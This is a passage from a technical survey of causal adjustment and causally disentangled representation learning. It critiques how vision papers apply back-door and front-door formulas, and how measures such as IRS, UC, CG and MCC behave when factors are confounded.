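In the comparison for SEAM, training on true pixel labels gives 80.8, so CONTA closed about a ninth of the gap to that score. Three rounds worked best, and a fourth lowered the score from 66.1 to 65.5. Each round estimates the context from the model's own masks, so their mistakes can carry over into the supposed confounder.

### Moving the average inside the softmax

A dictionary with n entries requires n predictions per picture. Both methods reduce this to one with an approximation. A network usually computes a score f_y for each label y and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to give probabilities. The approximation averages the scores instead of the probabilities:

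Σ_c P(c) softmax(f(x,c)) ≈ softmax(Σ_c P(c) f(x,c))

It works by replacing the ordinary mean with a normalised weighted geometric mean. For each label, this multiplies the values of exp(f_y(x,c)), each raised to the power P(c), and then rescales the products to sum to 1. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so the average moves into the exponent. If the score is also linear, f(x,c) = W₁x + W₂c, the average moves further in:

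Σ_c P(c) f(x,c) = W₁x + W₂c̄, where c̄ = Σ_c P(c) c

The approximation can be poor when predictions differ greatly between strata. Suppose a classifier gives the label "cow" a probability of 0.99 on a farm and 0.2 on a beach, and both places are equally common. The true average is 0.595, but the approximation gives 0.83.

If the dictionary and its weights are the same for every picture, c̄ is a constant vector, and W₂c̄ adds a constant to each label's score. An ordinary linear classifier already has such a constant, so the adjustment changes nothing.

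The 2020 methods avoid this because the vectors they average depend on the picture. In few-shot learning with m pre-training classes, the appended vector is 1/m times the sum of the class averages, each weighted by P(class|x), the probability of that class given the picture. The classifier can absorb the factor 1/m into W₂, which leaves an average weighted by P(class|x), although the adjustment was meant to replace weights of that kind with P(c). Their graph allows M to depend on the picture, so the algebra is consistent, but a network that made no adjustment could use the same input.

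The two-stage procedure with recorded places trains the network using each picture's own place before any averaging, but the 2020 methods compare the averaged prediction directly with the observed labels. In the cow example, 74% of the photographs with grass contain a cow, so a flexible network trained on the averaged prediction will output 0.74 for them, because that fits the labels best. The correct value of P(cow|do(grass)) is 0.5. The extra structure may still improve the classifier by limiting what it can learn from a few examples, but that improvement would not come from back-door adjustment.

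### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment does not require a record of the confounder. It uses a mediator M, a variable through which X affects Y, and requires three conditions:

- the whole effect of X on Y passes through M;
- no back-door path between X and M is open;
- X blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

The effect is then

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_m P(m|X) Σ_x′ P(Y|m,x′) P(x′)

where x′ runs over all values of X, whichever value the intervention sets.

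Suppose fertiliser affects milk yield only by making grass taller. Wealthier farmers use more fertiliser and also own better cows, but nobody recorded wealth. Half of the farms use fertiliser. Grass is tall on 80% of those farms and on 20% of the others. The table gives the share of farms with a high yield.

| Grass | With fertiliser | Without fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Short | 0.52 | 0.28 |

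Overall, 68% of farms with fertiliser have a high yield, compared with 32% of the others. The inner sum averages each row over the two halves of the farms, which gives 0.60 for tall grass and 0.40 for short grass. The outer sum combines these with the effect of fertiliser on grass:

P(high yield|do(fertiliser)) = 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56

Without fertiliser the result is 0.44. Fertiliser therefore accounts for 12 of the 36 percentage points, and wealth for the rest.

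Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020) used the formula for image captioning in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*. They treated the pre-training data as a confounder of the image features and the caption. Captioning systems often use a feature extractor that someone else trained, so its data may not be available for back-door adjustment. The mediator is a set of 9,590 common-sense relations, such as "apple is red", from the ConceptNet database. The system uses the image features to select relevant relations, then builds the caption from them. Yang and colleagues also made a back-door adjustment for the keywords they used to collect the relations, because those words affect the captions too.

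In the results below, CIDEr-D measures similarity to human-written captions, and the last column is the share of captions that mention an object not in the picture.

| Version | CIDEr-D | Mentions an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 125.3 | 13.7% |
| Mediator only | 126.5 | 12.3% |
| Mediator and average over x′ | 127.6 | 10.5% |
| Full method | 128.2 | 10.2% |

The error rate fell by 3.5 points, of which the mediator alone, with no causal adjustment, produced 1.4. The step that added the average over x′ also added another learned dictionary. The implementation departs from the formula in two ways. The weights on x′ should be the same for every image, but the network computes them from a context vector that depends on the image. The caption generator also receives image features directly, so not all of the effect passes through the mediator.

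*Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the output of the network's first part as the mediator, M. Each picture then determines its own M exactly, so the data never pair one picture's M with another picture x′. The fertiliser example would have the same gap if every farm with fertiliser had tall grass and no other farm did, because two of the table's four cells would be empty.

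Li and colleagues supply the missing probabilities by defining P(Y|m,x′) as the network's prediction after one training step on x′. In practice, they cluster the training pictures, sample from each cluster, take a trial step along the average gradient and train the network to predict well after that step. This resembles model-agnostic meta-learning, an established training method, and may help for the same reasons. But the probabilities depend on a definition that the researchers chose, and other definitions would fit the data equally well.

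### Can a learned dictionary replace a hidden confounder?

One argument for learned dictionaries comes from the deconfounder, a method Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2019 for estimating the effects of several causes A₁, …, A_m on an outcome Y. The deconfounder fits a factor model, which explains the correlations among the causes by a latent variable that makes them conditionally independent. It then adjusts for the inferred variable as if it were a recorded confounder C. The method assumes that no hidden confounder affects only one cause.

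In *Deconfounded Visual Grounding* (2021), Huang, Qin and colleagues applied this idea to finding the object that a phrase describes. In their data, phrases about sheep usually refer to something near the centre of the picture, so a model can choose the centre without considering the rest of the phrase. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the phrases, which is a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. They then grouped the compressed codes into ten clusters and used these as the confounder's values.

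D'Amour (2019), in *Comment*, a response to Wang and Blei's article, argues that a factor model cannot in general do this job. Write A for all the causes together and k(V,W) for the joint density of V and W divided by the product of their separate densities, a measure of how they depend on each other. The full distribution is then a product of three parts:

P(A,Y,C) = P(A,Y) × P(C) k(C,A) × k(Y,C|A)

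The data determine P(A,Y), and the factor model supplies P(C) k(C,A). Neither constrains k(Y,C|A), which describes how the confounder and the outcome are related among cases with the same causes.

In the cow example, suppose half of all photographs come from farms and half from beaches, and a factor model correctly infers that 90% of the photographs with grass and fences come from farms. Of all the photographs with grass and fences, 74% contain a cow. The rate could be 82% on farms and zero on beaches, or 71% on farms and 100% on beaches. Weighting the two places equally, to match their overall frequencies, gives an average of 41% in the first case and 86% in the second. The factor model's inference is correct in both cases and cannot be used to distinguish them.

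Adjustment fails in a different way when a factor model recovers C perfectly. If grass and fences appear only on farms, there are no examples of them at a beach, so the beach term of the sum cannot be estimated. Huang and colleagues face this problem because their encoder assigns exactly one code to each phrase, so the data never pair a phrase with another phrase's code.

D'Amour says that an earlier version of this criticism prompted three theorems in Wang and Blei's article. In one, the effects are identifiable if the causes and the confounder contribute to the outcome without interacting and the confounder is piecewise constant in the causes. Another sets aside some causes to measure the confounder. If these determine it exactly, and the remaining causes still vary enough at each value of the confounder, the effects of the remaining causes are identifiable. The last theorem covers comparisons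 between settings of the causes that imply the same value of the confounder.

D'Amour does not dispute these theorems but disagrees about how useful they are. One theorem assumes no interaction, which observational data cannot fully test, so a researcher has to believe it is true. The usual error bars will then shrink around one answer as data accumulate, even though other answers still fit the data. In the other two theorems, the confounder is effectively observed.

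D'Amour thinks the factor model is better used in these cases to check whether an effect can be estimated at all. The researcher looks for a function of the observed variables that makes the causes independent, and proceeds only if that function passes a test. Such tests are difficult, and they may show that the effect cannot be estimated.

Some of the vision researchers acknowledge the problem. Zhang and colleagues cite D'Amour in their conclusion and accept that approximating the context confounder is ill-posed. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (Qi, Niu and colleagues, 2019) treats users' preferences as the hidden confounder in systems that answer a series of questions about a picture. One version uses candidate answers to represent preferences and weights each answer by how common it is for that type of question. Qi and colleagues admit that this undermines the adjustment,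 because the weights must not depend on the question.

### Setting a whole image

Intervening on grass has a clear meaning, but the meaning of do(X=x) for a whole photograph depends on what Y represents. If Y is the animal in front of the camera, replacing the pixels doesn't change the animal, so P(Y|do(X=x)) equals P(Y), which is the same for every photograph and useless for classification. If Y is a label from an annotator who sees only the photograph, place can affect the label only through the pixels, so there is no back-door path and P(Y|do(X=x)) equals P(Y|X=x).

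Yue and colleagues draw an arrow from X to Y because they regard naming an object as reasoning from its features. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical version of their intervention, which is to photograph a sofa in every possible context. That would change the context and keep the object, so it is an intervention on C, not on X. They seem to want a classifier that would work if objects and contexts were independent. This aim is reasonable, but it doesn't need do(X), and testing it requires pictures in which someone has broken the usual pairing of object and context.

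### Separating the correction from added capacity

Adding a dictionary also gives the network more inputs and usually more weights to train. The few-shot results partly rule out the extra weights as an explanation for the gains, because the nearest-class-average classifier has no trained weights of its own and still gained 6.4 points in the comparison above. But it did receive new information, the average features of the pre-training classes. The gains also extended to test pictures that resembled the labelled ones, whereas removing a misleading shortcut should help mainly where the shortcut fails.

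As a control for CONTA, Zhang and colleagues kept the additional input but replaced M with the image's predicted mask. The SEAM score fell to 64.0, slightly below the 64.3 of SEAM alone, so extra input is not enough to improve the score. But M also contains the average shapes of all the classes, which could help without any causal correction.

Qi and colleagues reported gains of 15 to 16 points for four dialogue models, measured by how high each model ranked the answers people judged relevant. Their preferred version trains on human relevance scores of the same kind, which should raise the result whether or not the causal graph is right.

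A stricter experiment would change only the weighting, from P(c|x) to P(c), and keep the dictionary and the number of weights fixed. It would then test both versions on data with a deliberately altered link between a known confounder and the label.

### Two approaches from 2026

*Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines back-door and front-door adjustment in a network that predicts personality scores from video, sound and speech. Back-door adjustment handles age, gender and race, which the data record. It uses a dictionary of confounder features. For video and sound, the dictionary holds a running average of the features for each demographic combination, and for text it holds words whose frequency differs between groups. Front-door adjustment is meant to handle unrecorded influences such as mood. It uses two more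 dictionaries, built by clustering the training features.

The network computes the weights on all these dictionary entries from the current input, but the formulas require fixed weights for the back-door sum and the average over x′. The graph also violates a condition of front-door adjustment, because its hidden confounders affect both the input X and the mediator M. Front-door adjustment allows hidden common causes of X and Y, but not of X and M.

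The measured improvements are modest. Accuracy, defined as 1 minus the average absolute error, was 0.9211 on a public benchmark, compared with 0.9199 for the best earlier method. On a new set of 839 student videos, it was 0.9290, compared with 0.9169. The gap in predicted scores between age groups on the public benchmark was 0.352, compared with 0.394 for the strongest competing method. In a harder test that trained on male students and tested on female students, the method scored 0.939 and a competing method scored 0.906. Removing both causal modules lowered accuracy to 0.9147 on the benchmark and 0.9092 on the student videos, but this also removed the modules' dictionaries and weights.

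*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that more than one answer may fit the data. For example, the cow photographs give only a range for P(cow|do(grass)) if the place isn't recorded. Of 1,000 photographs, 370 have both grass and a cow. Any number of the 500 without grass, from 0 to 500, could have a cow if someone added grass, so the probability lies between 0.37 and 0.87. Statisticians call these limits Manski bounds.

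Chen and colleagues generate images under an intervention on one labelled attribute, such as a person's age. This is easier to interpret than an intervention that sets the whole image. In their simplest example, the attribute is whether a handwritten digit is 0 or 1, and a hidden variable affects both the digit and the background colour. Ordinary image generators reproduced the confounded association. An earlier causal generator came closer to the correct result. Repeated training from different random starts gave nearly the same prediction each time, even though the Manski bounds allowed many others, so agreement between training runs is poor evidence that the data determine the answer.

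Their model, CAUVADE, is a variational autoencoder in which the hidden confounder is a discrete latent variable with K possible values. To generate an image under do(X=x), it draws the confounder and the other latent variables from their overall distribution, sets the attribute to x and decodes the result. Chen and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, models with a discrete confounder can still approximate the observed and interventional image distributions of any compatible SCM as closely as desired.

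The researchers then fit the model repeatedly, varying a term in the objective that controls entropy, meaning the uncertainty about the confounder's value given the image. Different settings give different predictions for the same intervention, but the model still fits the data well. On the digits and on photographs of faces, the predictions varied but stayed within the Manski bounds. On chest X-rays, the generated images were closer to a reference set without the confounding than those of other methods were.

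Chen and colleagues prove that, under local conditions, changing the entropy changes the predicted effect. They do not guarantee that the fitted models include every model compatible with the data, so even if all the fitted models predict a similar effect, another that fits equally well could predict a different one.

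## Defining and measuring separation when factors share a cause

Adjusting for a confounder corrects the link between an input and a label, but does not determine how the network represents the input. Learning one latent variable for colour and another for shape requires a definition of separation that still works when colour and shape are correlated. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2019) bases its definition on the process that produces the data, not on the statistics of the latent variables.

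### The disentangled causal process

Their model has confounders C, generative factors G₁, …, G_K and an observation X:

C := N_C

G_i := f_i(C, N_i) for each factor i

X := g(G₁, …, G_K, N_X)

The noise terms N are independent of one another. The confounders may influence any of the factors, but no factor influences another. Suter and colleagues call this a disentangled causal process. In one of their examples, a robot handles 3D-printed objects. If the printers can make some shapes only in certain colours, shape and colour are correlated, but repainting an object doesn't change its shape.

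Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *C-Disentanglement*, use pictures of fruit, where the type of fruit makes colour, shape and size correlated. Suppose that apples and bananas are equally common. An apple is red with probability 0.9 and round with probability 0.9. For a banana, both probabilities are 0.1. Within each type, colour and shape are independent. The expected counts for 1,000 pictures are:

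| Type | Red and round | Red, not round | Round, not red | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Banana | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| Both | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

Several properties follow from the equations.

- The factors are usually dependent overall. Of the 500 red fruits, 410 are round, so P(round|red) = 0.82, although only half of all the fruits are round. The correlation between red and round is 0.64.
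- They are independent once C is known, because only their separate noise terms still vary. Among apples, 90% of the red ones are round, and so are 90% of the others.
- An intervention on one factor leaves the others alone, because no factor appears in another's equation. If someone paints every fruit red, half of the fruits are still apples, so P(round|do(red)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- They generally become dependent again once X is known, because X is a collider.

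Suter and colleagues prove two more properties that matter for measurement. The factors contain all the information about C that is relevant to X, since C affects the picture only through them. A representation can therefore describe the picture fully without a latent variable for the type of fruit. The other property concerns the back-door paths from a factor G_j to the picture, which all have the form G_j ← C → G_i → X. Adjusting for the remaining factors blocks them:

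P(X|do(G_j=g)) = Σ P(X|g, g_rest) P(g_rest)

The sum runs over all values g_rest of the other factors. This lets us calculate the effect of colour on a picture without recording the confounder, provided every other factor has a label.

### Independent variables that mix the factors

An encoder that separates colour from shape could compute two latent variables, one that is 1 for red fruits and another that is 1 for round fruits. These variables would have a correlation of 0.64, the same as the factors. A method that penalises total correlation would therefore penalise this encoder by 0.32 bits, even though it represents both factors correctly.

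Another encoder avoids the penalty. It keeps the variable for red but replaces the one for round with "match", which is 1 if the fruit is both red and round or neither, and 0 otherwise. Match is 1 for 82% of the red fruits and 82% of the others, so the two latent variables are independent. They also preserve all the information about colour and shape, because colour and match together determine the shape. A training objective that rewards reconstruction and independence therefore favours this encoder.

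If someone intervenes by painting a red apple green, its shape stays the same but match changes from 1 to 0, so a shape classifier that relies on match would make a mistake. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, in which a latent variable for "round and red" helps to recognise apples until a green one appears.

Causal and statistical disentanglement therefore do not imply each other. Red and round are causally but not statistically disentangled, while red and match are statistically but not causally disentangled. Knowing the fruit type helps to distinguish the two pairs. Among apples, red and round are independent, but match is 1 for 90% of the red apples and only 10% of the others.

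It also matters which variables the intervention sets. Liu and colleagues call a representation causally disentangled if setting all the other latent variables leaves the distribution of Z_i unchanged:

P(Z_i|do(Z_rest=z), X) = P(Z_i|X)

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. An ordinary encoder computes each latent variable directly from the image, not from other latent variables, so overwriting one never changes the rest, even in the pair red and match. Suter and colleagues instead intervene on the true factors and observe how the encoder's output changes, which exposes the mixture.

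### What the definition leaves out

The model does not allow factors to cause one another. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (Ong, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures in which the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. Moving the pendulum should move the shadow, so a correct latent variable for the shadow has to change too. A test that requires each latent variable to stay unchanged under interventions on the other factors would penalise that change.

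Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, call the approach of Suter and colleagues weak disentanglement because it recovers the factors but not the confounders or any causal relations among the factors. Strong disentanglement recovers all three. They suggest that weak disentanglement suits properties of an object, such as a ball's colour, shape and material, while strong disentanglement suits objects that act on each other, such as a ball, the wind and a player.

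*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) builds on the weak version. It starts from the same causal process and adds a categorical "mode" to an attribute, so that one value of the attribute can cover several distinct kinds of data.

### The interventional robustness score

Suter and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1, the interventional robustness score (IRS). To score a latent variable Z as a representation of factor G_i, they hold G_i fixed, change everything else and measure how far Z moves. The calculation has four steps:

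1. Set G_i to a value g_i and find the average of Z while the other factors vary at their overall frequencies. Then set the other factors to particular values as well and find the new average. The distance between the two averages is the shift.
2. Take the largest shift that any setting of the other factors produces.
3. Average these worst cases over the values of G_i, weighted by how common each value is.
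4. Divide by the largest distance between the overall average of Z and its average under any setting of all the factors, then subtract the result from 1.

As a formula, where d is the distance:

shift(g_i, g_rest) = d(E[Z|do(g_i)], E[Z|do(g_i, g_rest)])

IRS = 1 − E_{g_i}[max over g_rest of shift(g_i, g_rest)] / max over g of d(E[Z], E[Z|do(g)])

A score of 1 means that Z depends only on G_i. The latent variable for round scores 1 because shape alone determines its value, whatever the colour. With colour held fixed, match scores 0.39. If all the fruit is painted red, match averages 0.5, since half of the fruits are round. Making the fruit round as well changes match to 1, and making it not round changes match to 0, so the worst shift is 0.5. The worst shift is the same for fruit that is not red. Match averages 0.82 overall, and its farthest value from that average is 0, a distance of 0.82.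 The score is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.82 = 0.39. Holding shape fixed instead of colour gives the same score, so match does not represent either factor reliably.

Without the interventions, this calculation would give a different score. Among the red fruits in the data, match averages 0.82. Using that average instead of 0.5 in the first step would raise the worst shift to 0.82 and lower the score to 0. The confounder would then have affected the score even though the encoder had not changed.

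Nobody has to paint any fruit to obtain the interventional average. It can be estimated from labelled pictures by giving each picture the weight

w = P(g_rest) / (N × P(g))

where N is the number of pictures, g is the picture's full set of factor values and g_rest contains the values of the factors that the intervention leaves alone. For the intervention that sets the colour to red, the 410 red, round fruits together receive half of the total weight, and the 90 red fruits that are not round receive the other half. The calculation time grows only in proportion to the number of pictures. But the number of combinations of factor values grows exponentially with the number of factors, so rare combinations may have too few pictures for a reliable average.

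A latent variable's score is its highest IRS over all the factors, and the variable is taken to represent the factor that gives this maximum. The same calculation works for groups of latent variables, which is useful because an encoder may represent an angle by its sine and cosine. It can also test for a particular nuisance. In the retinopathy example, a researcher could vary only the lighting and check how much the features change.

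### Five autoencoders compared

Suter and colleagues compared five kinds of VAE on pictures of simple figures that vary in shape, scale, orientation and position. Each model had ten latent variables and used the settings from its original publication. The comparison included three other measures.

The feature importance measure uses random forests (collections of decision trees) trained to predict each factor from the latent variables. A latent variable scores highly if it helps to predict only one factor. The mutual information measure similarly tests whether a latent variable shares information with only one factor. Informativeness is the accuracy of the random forests' predictions, so it shows how much information about the factors the representation retains.

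| Model | IRS | Feature importance | Mutual information | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Annealed β-VAE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| FactorVAE | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

β-TCVAE came first on IRS and last on feature importance. Suter and colleagues give several reasons. The developers of β-TCVAE had not counted shape as a factor when they tuned it, and the model ended up using only a few of its latent variables. The measures treat unused variables differently. Feature importance takes a simple average over all ten, while IRS gives more weight to variables that move a lot. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the averaging and says little about how well the variables in use separate the factors.

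A latent variable from DIP-VAE, a model that also encourages independence, is a better example of why IRS is useful. The variable's average value changes almost linearly with the shape's scale. Among the 50 latent variables of the five models, it ranked in the top 18% for feature importance and the top 33% for mutual information, but in the bottom 4% for IRS. Even at a fixed scale, changing the shape's position or orientation could change the variable considerably. The other measures treat factors one at a time and average over the data. They can therefore miss rare changes and the combined effect of several factors, which a worst-case measure like IRS is designed to detect.

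The right standard depends on the use. A robot that must not drop things needs features that never change much in response to factors they aren't meant to encode, so the worst case matters. For someone who only wants to sort pictures by scale, a latent variable that tracks scale nearly all the time may be enough. The comparison also leaves the causal part of the score largely untested, because a benchmark that contains every combination of factor values equally often has no confounding, and the interventional averages are then the same as ordinary ones.

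### Unconfoundedness and counterfactual generativeness

*On Causally Disentangled Representations* (Reddy, Godfrey L and Balasubramanian, 2021) criticizes IRS for evaluating only the encoder. Two strongly correlated factors can share one latent variable without this showing up in the IRS, which also doesn't measure whether the decoder can produce a usable image. The paper proposes a separate measure for each problem.

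Unconfoundedness (UC) measures how far the factors have latent variables of their own. It starts by assigning a set of latent variables Z_I to each factor, using IRS to find the ones that best resist changes in the other factors. The researcher chooses how many variables each factor gets, a number that Reddy and colleagues call ρ. UC then measures the overlap for every pair of factors:

UC = 1 − average over pairs of |Z_I ∩ Z_J| / |Z_I ∪ Z_J|

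The fraction is the number of latent variables that both factors use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. UC is 1 if no two factors share a variable and 0 if all of them use the same set. If one factor uses variables 1, 2 and 3 and another uses 2, 3 and 6, they share two of four variables, so UC is 0.5. Reddy and colleagues note that this score is generous for so much overlap, and they recommend using UC only to compare models.

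UC also does not measure how well the assigned variables describe their factors. The models in these experiments had 64 latent variables, and picking five at random for each factor would give a UC of about 0.96, because random sets of that size seldom overlap much.

Counterfactual generativeness (CG) tests the decoder. If an encoder has separated a ball from its background, changing the latent variables for the background should change only the background in the generated picture. To check this for a factor i and a picture x, the researcher needs a classifier that already recognises the values of that factor:

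1. Encode the picture, decode it without any change, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the factor's current value, such as "cone".
2. Reset the latent variables assigned to the factor to a baseline, which is normally as far as possible from their current values. Decode again, and call the change in probability a_i(x).
3. Go back to the original latent variables, reset all the ones not assigned to the factor, and call the change in probability b_i(x).

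Ideally, a_i(x) is 1 and b_i(x) is 0. With n factors and L pictures, the score is

CG = (1/n) Σ_i |(1/L) Σ_x (a_i(x) − b_i(x))|

Because CG uses an absolute value, it also gives 1, the score for perfect separation, when the assigned variables have no effect on the factor (a_i = 0) and the others control it completely (b_i = 1). A researcher should therefore check a_i and b_i separately before trusting CG.

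### The CANDLE pictures

Most earlier benchmarks contained every combination of factors, so Reddy and colleagues made CANDLE, a data set with built-in correlations. It has 12,546 computer-generated pictures of a simple object in a photographed scene. Its six factors are the object's shape, colour, size and rotation, the direction of an artificial light, and the scene, which is one of 16 places such as a beach or a garage.

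The correlations come from rules that exclude certain combinations. No large objects appear in the hall, no small ones in the garage and no yellow ones on the bridge, where they would be hard to see. Reddy and colleagues call this observed confounding. Leaving out pictures that would look wrong is closer to selection than to confounding, although a common cause could produce the same pattern. They also describe an unobserved confounder, the scene's natural light, which interacts with the artificial light and the object's shadow.

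The table gives results with five latent variables assigned to each factor. The semi-supervised models had labels for 10% of the pictures. The last one also had a box around the object in each picture and was penalized more for reconstruction errors inside the box.

| Model | IRS | UC | CG |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
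| FactorVAE | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Semi-supervised FactorVAE | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| The same with object boxes | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

FactorVAE has the best IRS, but its factors share most of their latent variables. Labels and boxes roughly double its UC but lower its IRS. All the models reproduced the scenery well but often lost the object, which covers few pixels. Reddy and colleagues attribute much of the CG score to the scene alone. A low score on CANDLE may therefore mean that a model never represented the object's colour and shape, rather than that it mixed them up. Even with the boxes, some generated pictures contained more than one object.

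A cleaner test of confounding would compare the same models on data with and without it. Reddy and colleagues did this with dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes, by keeping only certain combinations, such as small squares at the top left. With one latent variable per factor, the results were:

| Model | UC, all combinations | UC, confounded | CG, all combinations | CG, confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
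| β-VAE | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| FactorVAE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Semi-supervised DIP-VAE | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Five factors make ten pairs, so a UC of 0.90 means that only one pair shares a latent variable. Confounding lowered the scores of β-TCVAE a lot and those of FactorVAE very little. The UC of the semi-supervised DIP-VAE doubled, and the CG of the ordinary DIP-VAE also rose. Scores generally fell, as Reddy and colleagues say, but the exceptions are so large that a single comparison between two models is weak evidence. CG scores were also low on the unconfounded data, where the best was 0.19, so confounding cannot be the main reason for low scores.

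### Can a barely trained model score well?

Reddy and colleagues support their objection to IRS with an extreme case. They made 432 pictures in which every cylinder was red, every cone green and every cube blue. A β-VAE trained for only ten epochs (passes through the data) reconstructed them badly but had an IRS of 0.99. After further training improved the reconstructions, the IRS was still 0.99. UC was 0, and varying the latent variables changed colour and shape together.

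A robust latent variable need not be a useful one. A variable scores high on IRS if it changes little when the other factors change, whether or not the image can be reconstructed from it. This is one reason to report informativeness or reconstruction error alongside IRS.

However, the data probably explain part of the result. The algorithm of Suter and colleagues can compare only combinations that occur in the data. If every cylinder is red, fixing the shape to a cylinder leaves only one colour, so there is no shift to measure and almost any encoder would receive a high score.

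The UC of 0 has a similar explanation. The colour and shape labels divide these pictures into the same three groups, so a procedure that uses the labels to assign latent variables to factors will give both factors the same variables. An encoder that did separate colour from shape would also get 0. Distinguishing that encoder from the β-VAE would require at least one new picture, such as a green cylinder. UC relies on IRS to assign the variables, so it isn't a fully independent check on IRS.

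### Ordinary measures on correlated data

Many papers still report measures that have no causal component. The most common is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent variable with one factor and averages the strength of the correlations. In the fruit example, suppose an encoder computes 2 × red + round and red + 2 × round, so both of its latent variables mix the factors. If colour and shape were independent, its MCC would be 0.89. With the correlation of 0.64, its MCC is 0.96.

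Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested this effect by constructing encoders whose outputs were known functions of the factors and changing only the correlation among the factors. The MCC of mixed encoders rose as high as 0.97. The paper also proves that this MCC approaches 1 as the correlation does. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) gives a case with causally related factors in which the MCC is exactly 1 even though two of the factors are still mixed.

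The feature-importance measure, usually called DCI disentanglement, errs in the other direction. Joshi and colleagues found that its score drops when the factors are correlated and falls almost to zero for encoders with only moderate mixing. Liu and colleagues accordingly expect a good representation of confounded data to score low, but the measure is then hard to use because a representation that has separated nothing can also score low. A third measure, R², shows how well a linear formula can recover the factors from the latent variables. It was unaffected by correlation, but it cannot distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

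Small samples are another source of error. Joshi and colleagues computed the MCC for a representation made of random numbers, with half as many latent variables as samples, and got 0.83. They recommend reporting the score of such a random encoder along with every result. They did not test IRS, UC or CG, but a random encoder's score would also have been informative for the β-VAE trained for ten epochs.

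Since each measure misses different problems, some researchers combine several. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) ranks models by their average position on four measures, one each for independence, disentanglement, informativeness and response to interventions (IRS). An average rank is less likely to favor a model that scores well on only one measure, but it hides disagreements between measures, like the one that revealed the problem with the DIP-VAE variable.

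### What the measures need to know

The three causal measures all need the true factors, at least for a set of test pictures:

| Measure | Labels for the true factors | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| IRS | Yes | Pictures of the combinations that the interventions would create |
| UC | Yes | The requirements of IRS and a choice of how many latent variables each factor gets |
| CG | Yes | The requirements of UC, a decoder and a classifier for every factor |

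The labels must cover every factor that shares a confounder with the one of interest, because the adjustment relies on them to block the back-door paths. This is easy for CANDLE, where a program set the factors, and usually impossible for ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues did not calculate UC or CG for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because nobody knows its full set of generative factors. They instead used a score based on independent support, which needs no labels but checks only whether the latent variables can take their values in every combination.

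Without labels, researchers often change one latent variable at a time and look at the decoded pictures. This can reveal that a variable controls both colour and shape. But a person has to judge the pictures, and the method tests only the decoder. It does not show whether the encoder would give the same value for shape if someone painted the real object a different colour and photographed it again.

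## Training representations whose factors share a cause

An objective that rewards independent latent variables distorts a representation when the factors share a cause. Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) give formulas for the linear case in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.64, like colour and shape in the fruit pictures, and a representation starts with an exact copy of each. Making the two latent variables uncorrelated lowers the best possible correlation between each variable and its factor from 1 to 0.94, and a change of one standard deviation in shape alone now moves the colour variable by 0.44 standard deviations. Under a stricter rule that the colour variable must be uncorrelated with shape, its correlation with colour falls to 0.77 and the unwanted movement rises to 0.83 standard deviations.

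A better objective has to allow correlated latent variables but still reject variables that mix several factors. Researchers have tried considering which combinations of values occur, regardless of how often, and requiring independence only among images with the same value of the confounder.

### Independent support

Wang and Jordan, in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, replace independence with a condition on the support of the latent variables, meaning the set of values they can take:

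supp(Z₁, …, Z_d) = supp(Z₁) × … × supp(Z_d)

The range of each variable must not depend on the others, even if some combinations are much more common. In a scatter plot of two such variables, the points fill a rectangle, although most may lie near a diagonal.

Wang and Jordan prove that the factors of the disentangled causal process meet this condition if the confounder satisfies positivity, which means that any value a factor can take must be possible for every value of the confounder. If some bananas are red and some are round, a red, round banana must be possible, because colour and shape have separate noise terms. Such bananas make up 5 of the 1,000 pictures in the fruit example.

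In Wang and Jordan's two-variable example, Z₁ ranges from 1 to 2 and Z₂ from 0 to 2. An encoder that mixes them might compute their sum, Z₁ + Z₂, and their difference, Z₁ − Z₂. If the sum is 4, both factors must be 2, so the difference must be 0, but if the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The range of the difference therefore depends on the sum, and the mixture fails the test regardless of how often each pair of factor values occurs.

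The independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures the size of the failure. It rescales each latent variable to run from 0 to 1 and finds the possible combination that lies farthest from anything the representation produces:

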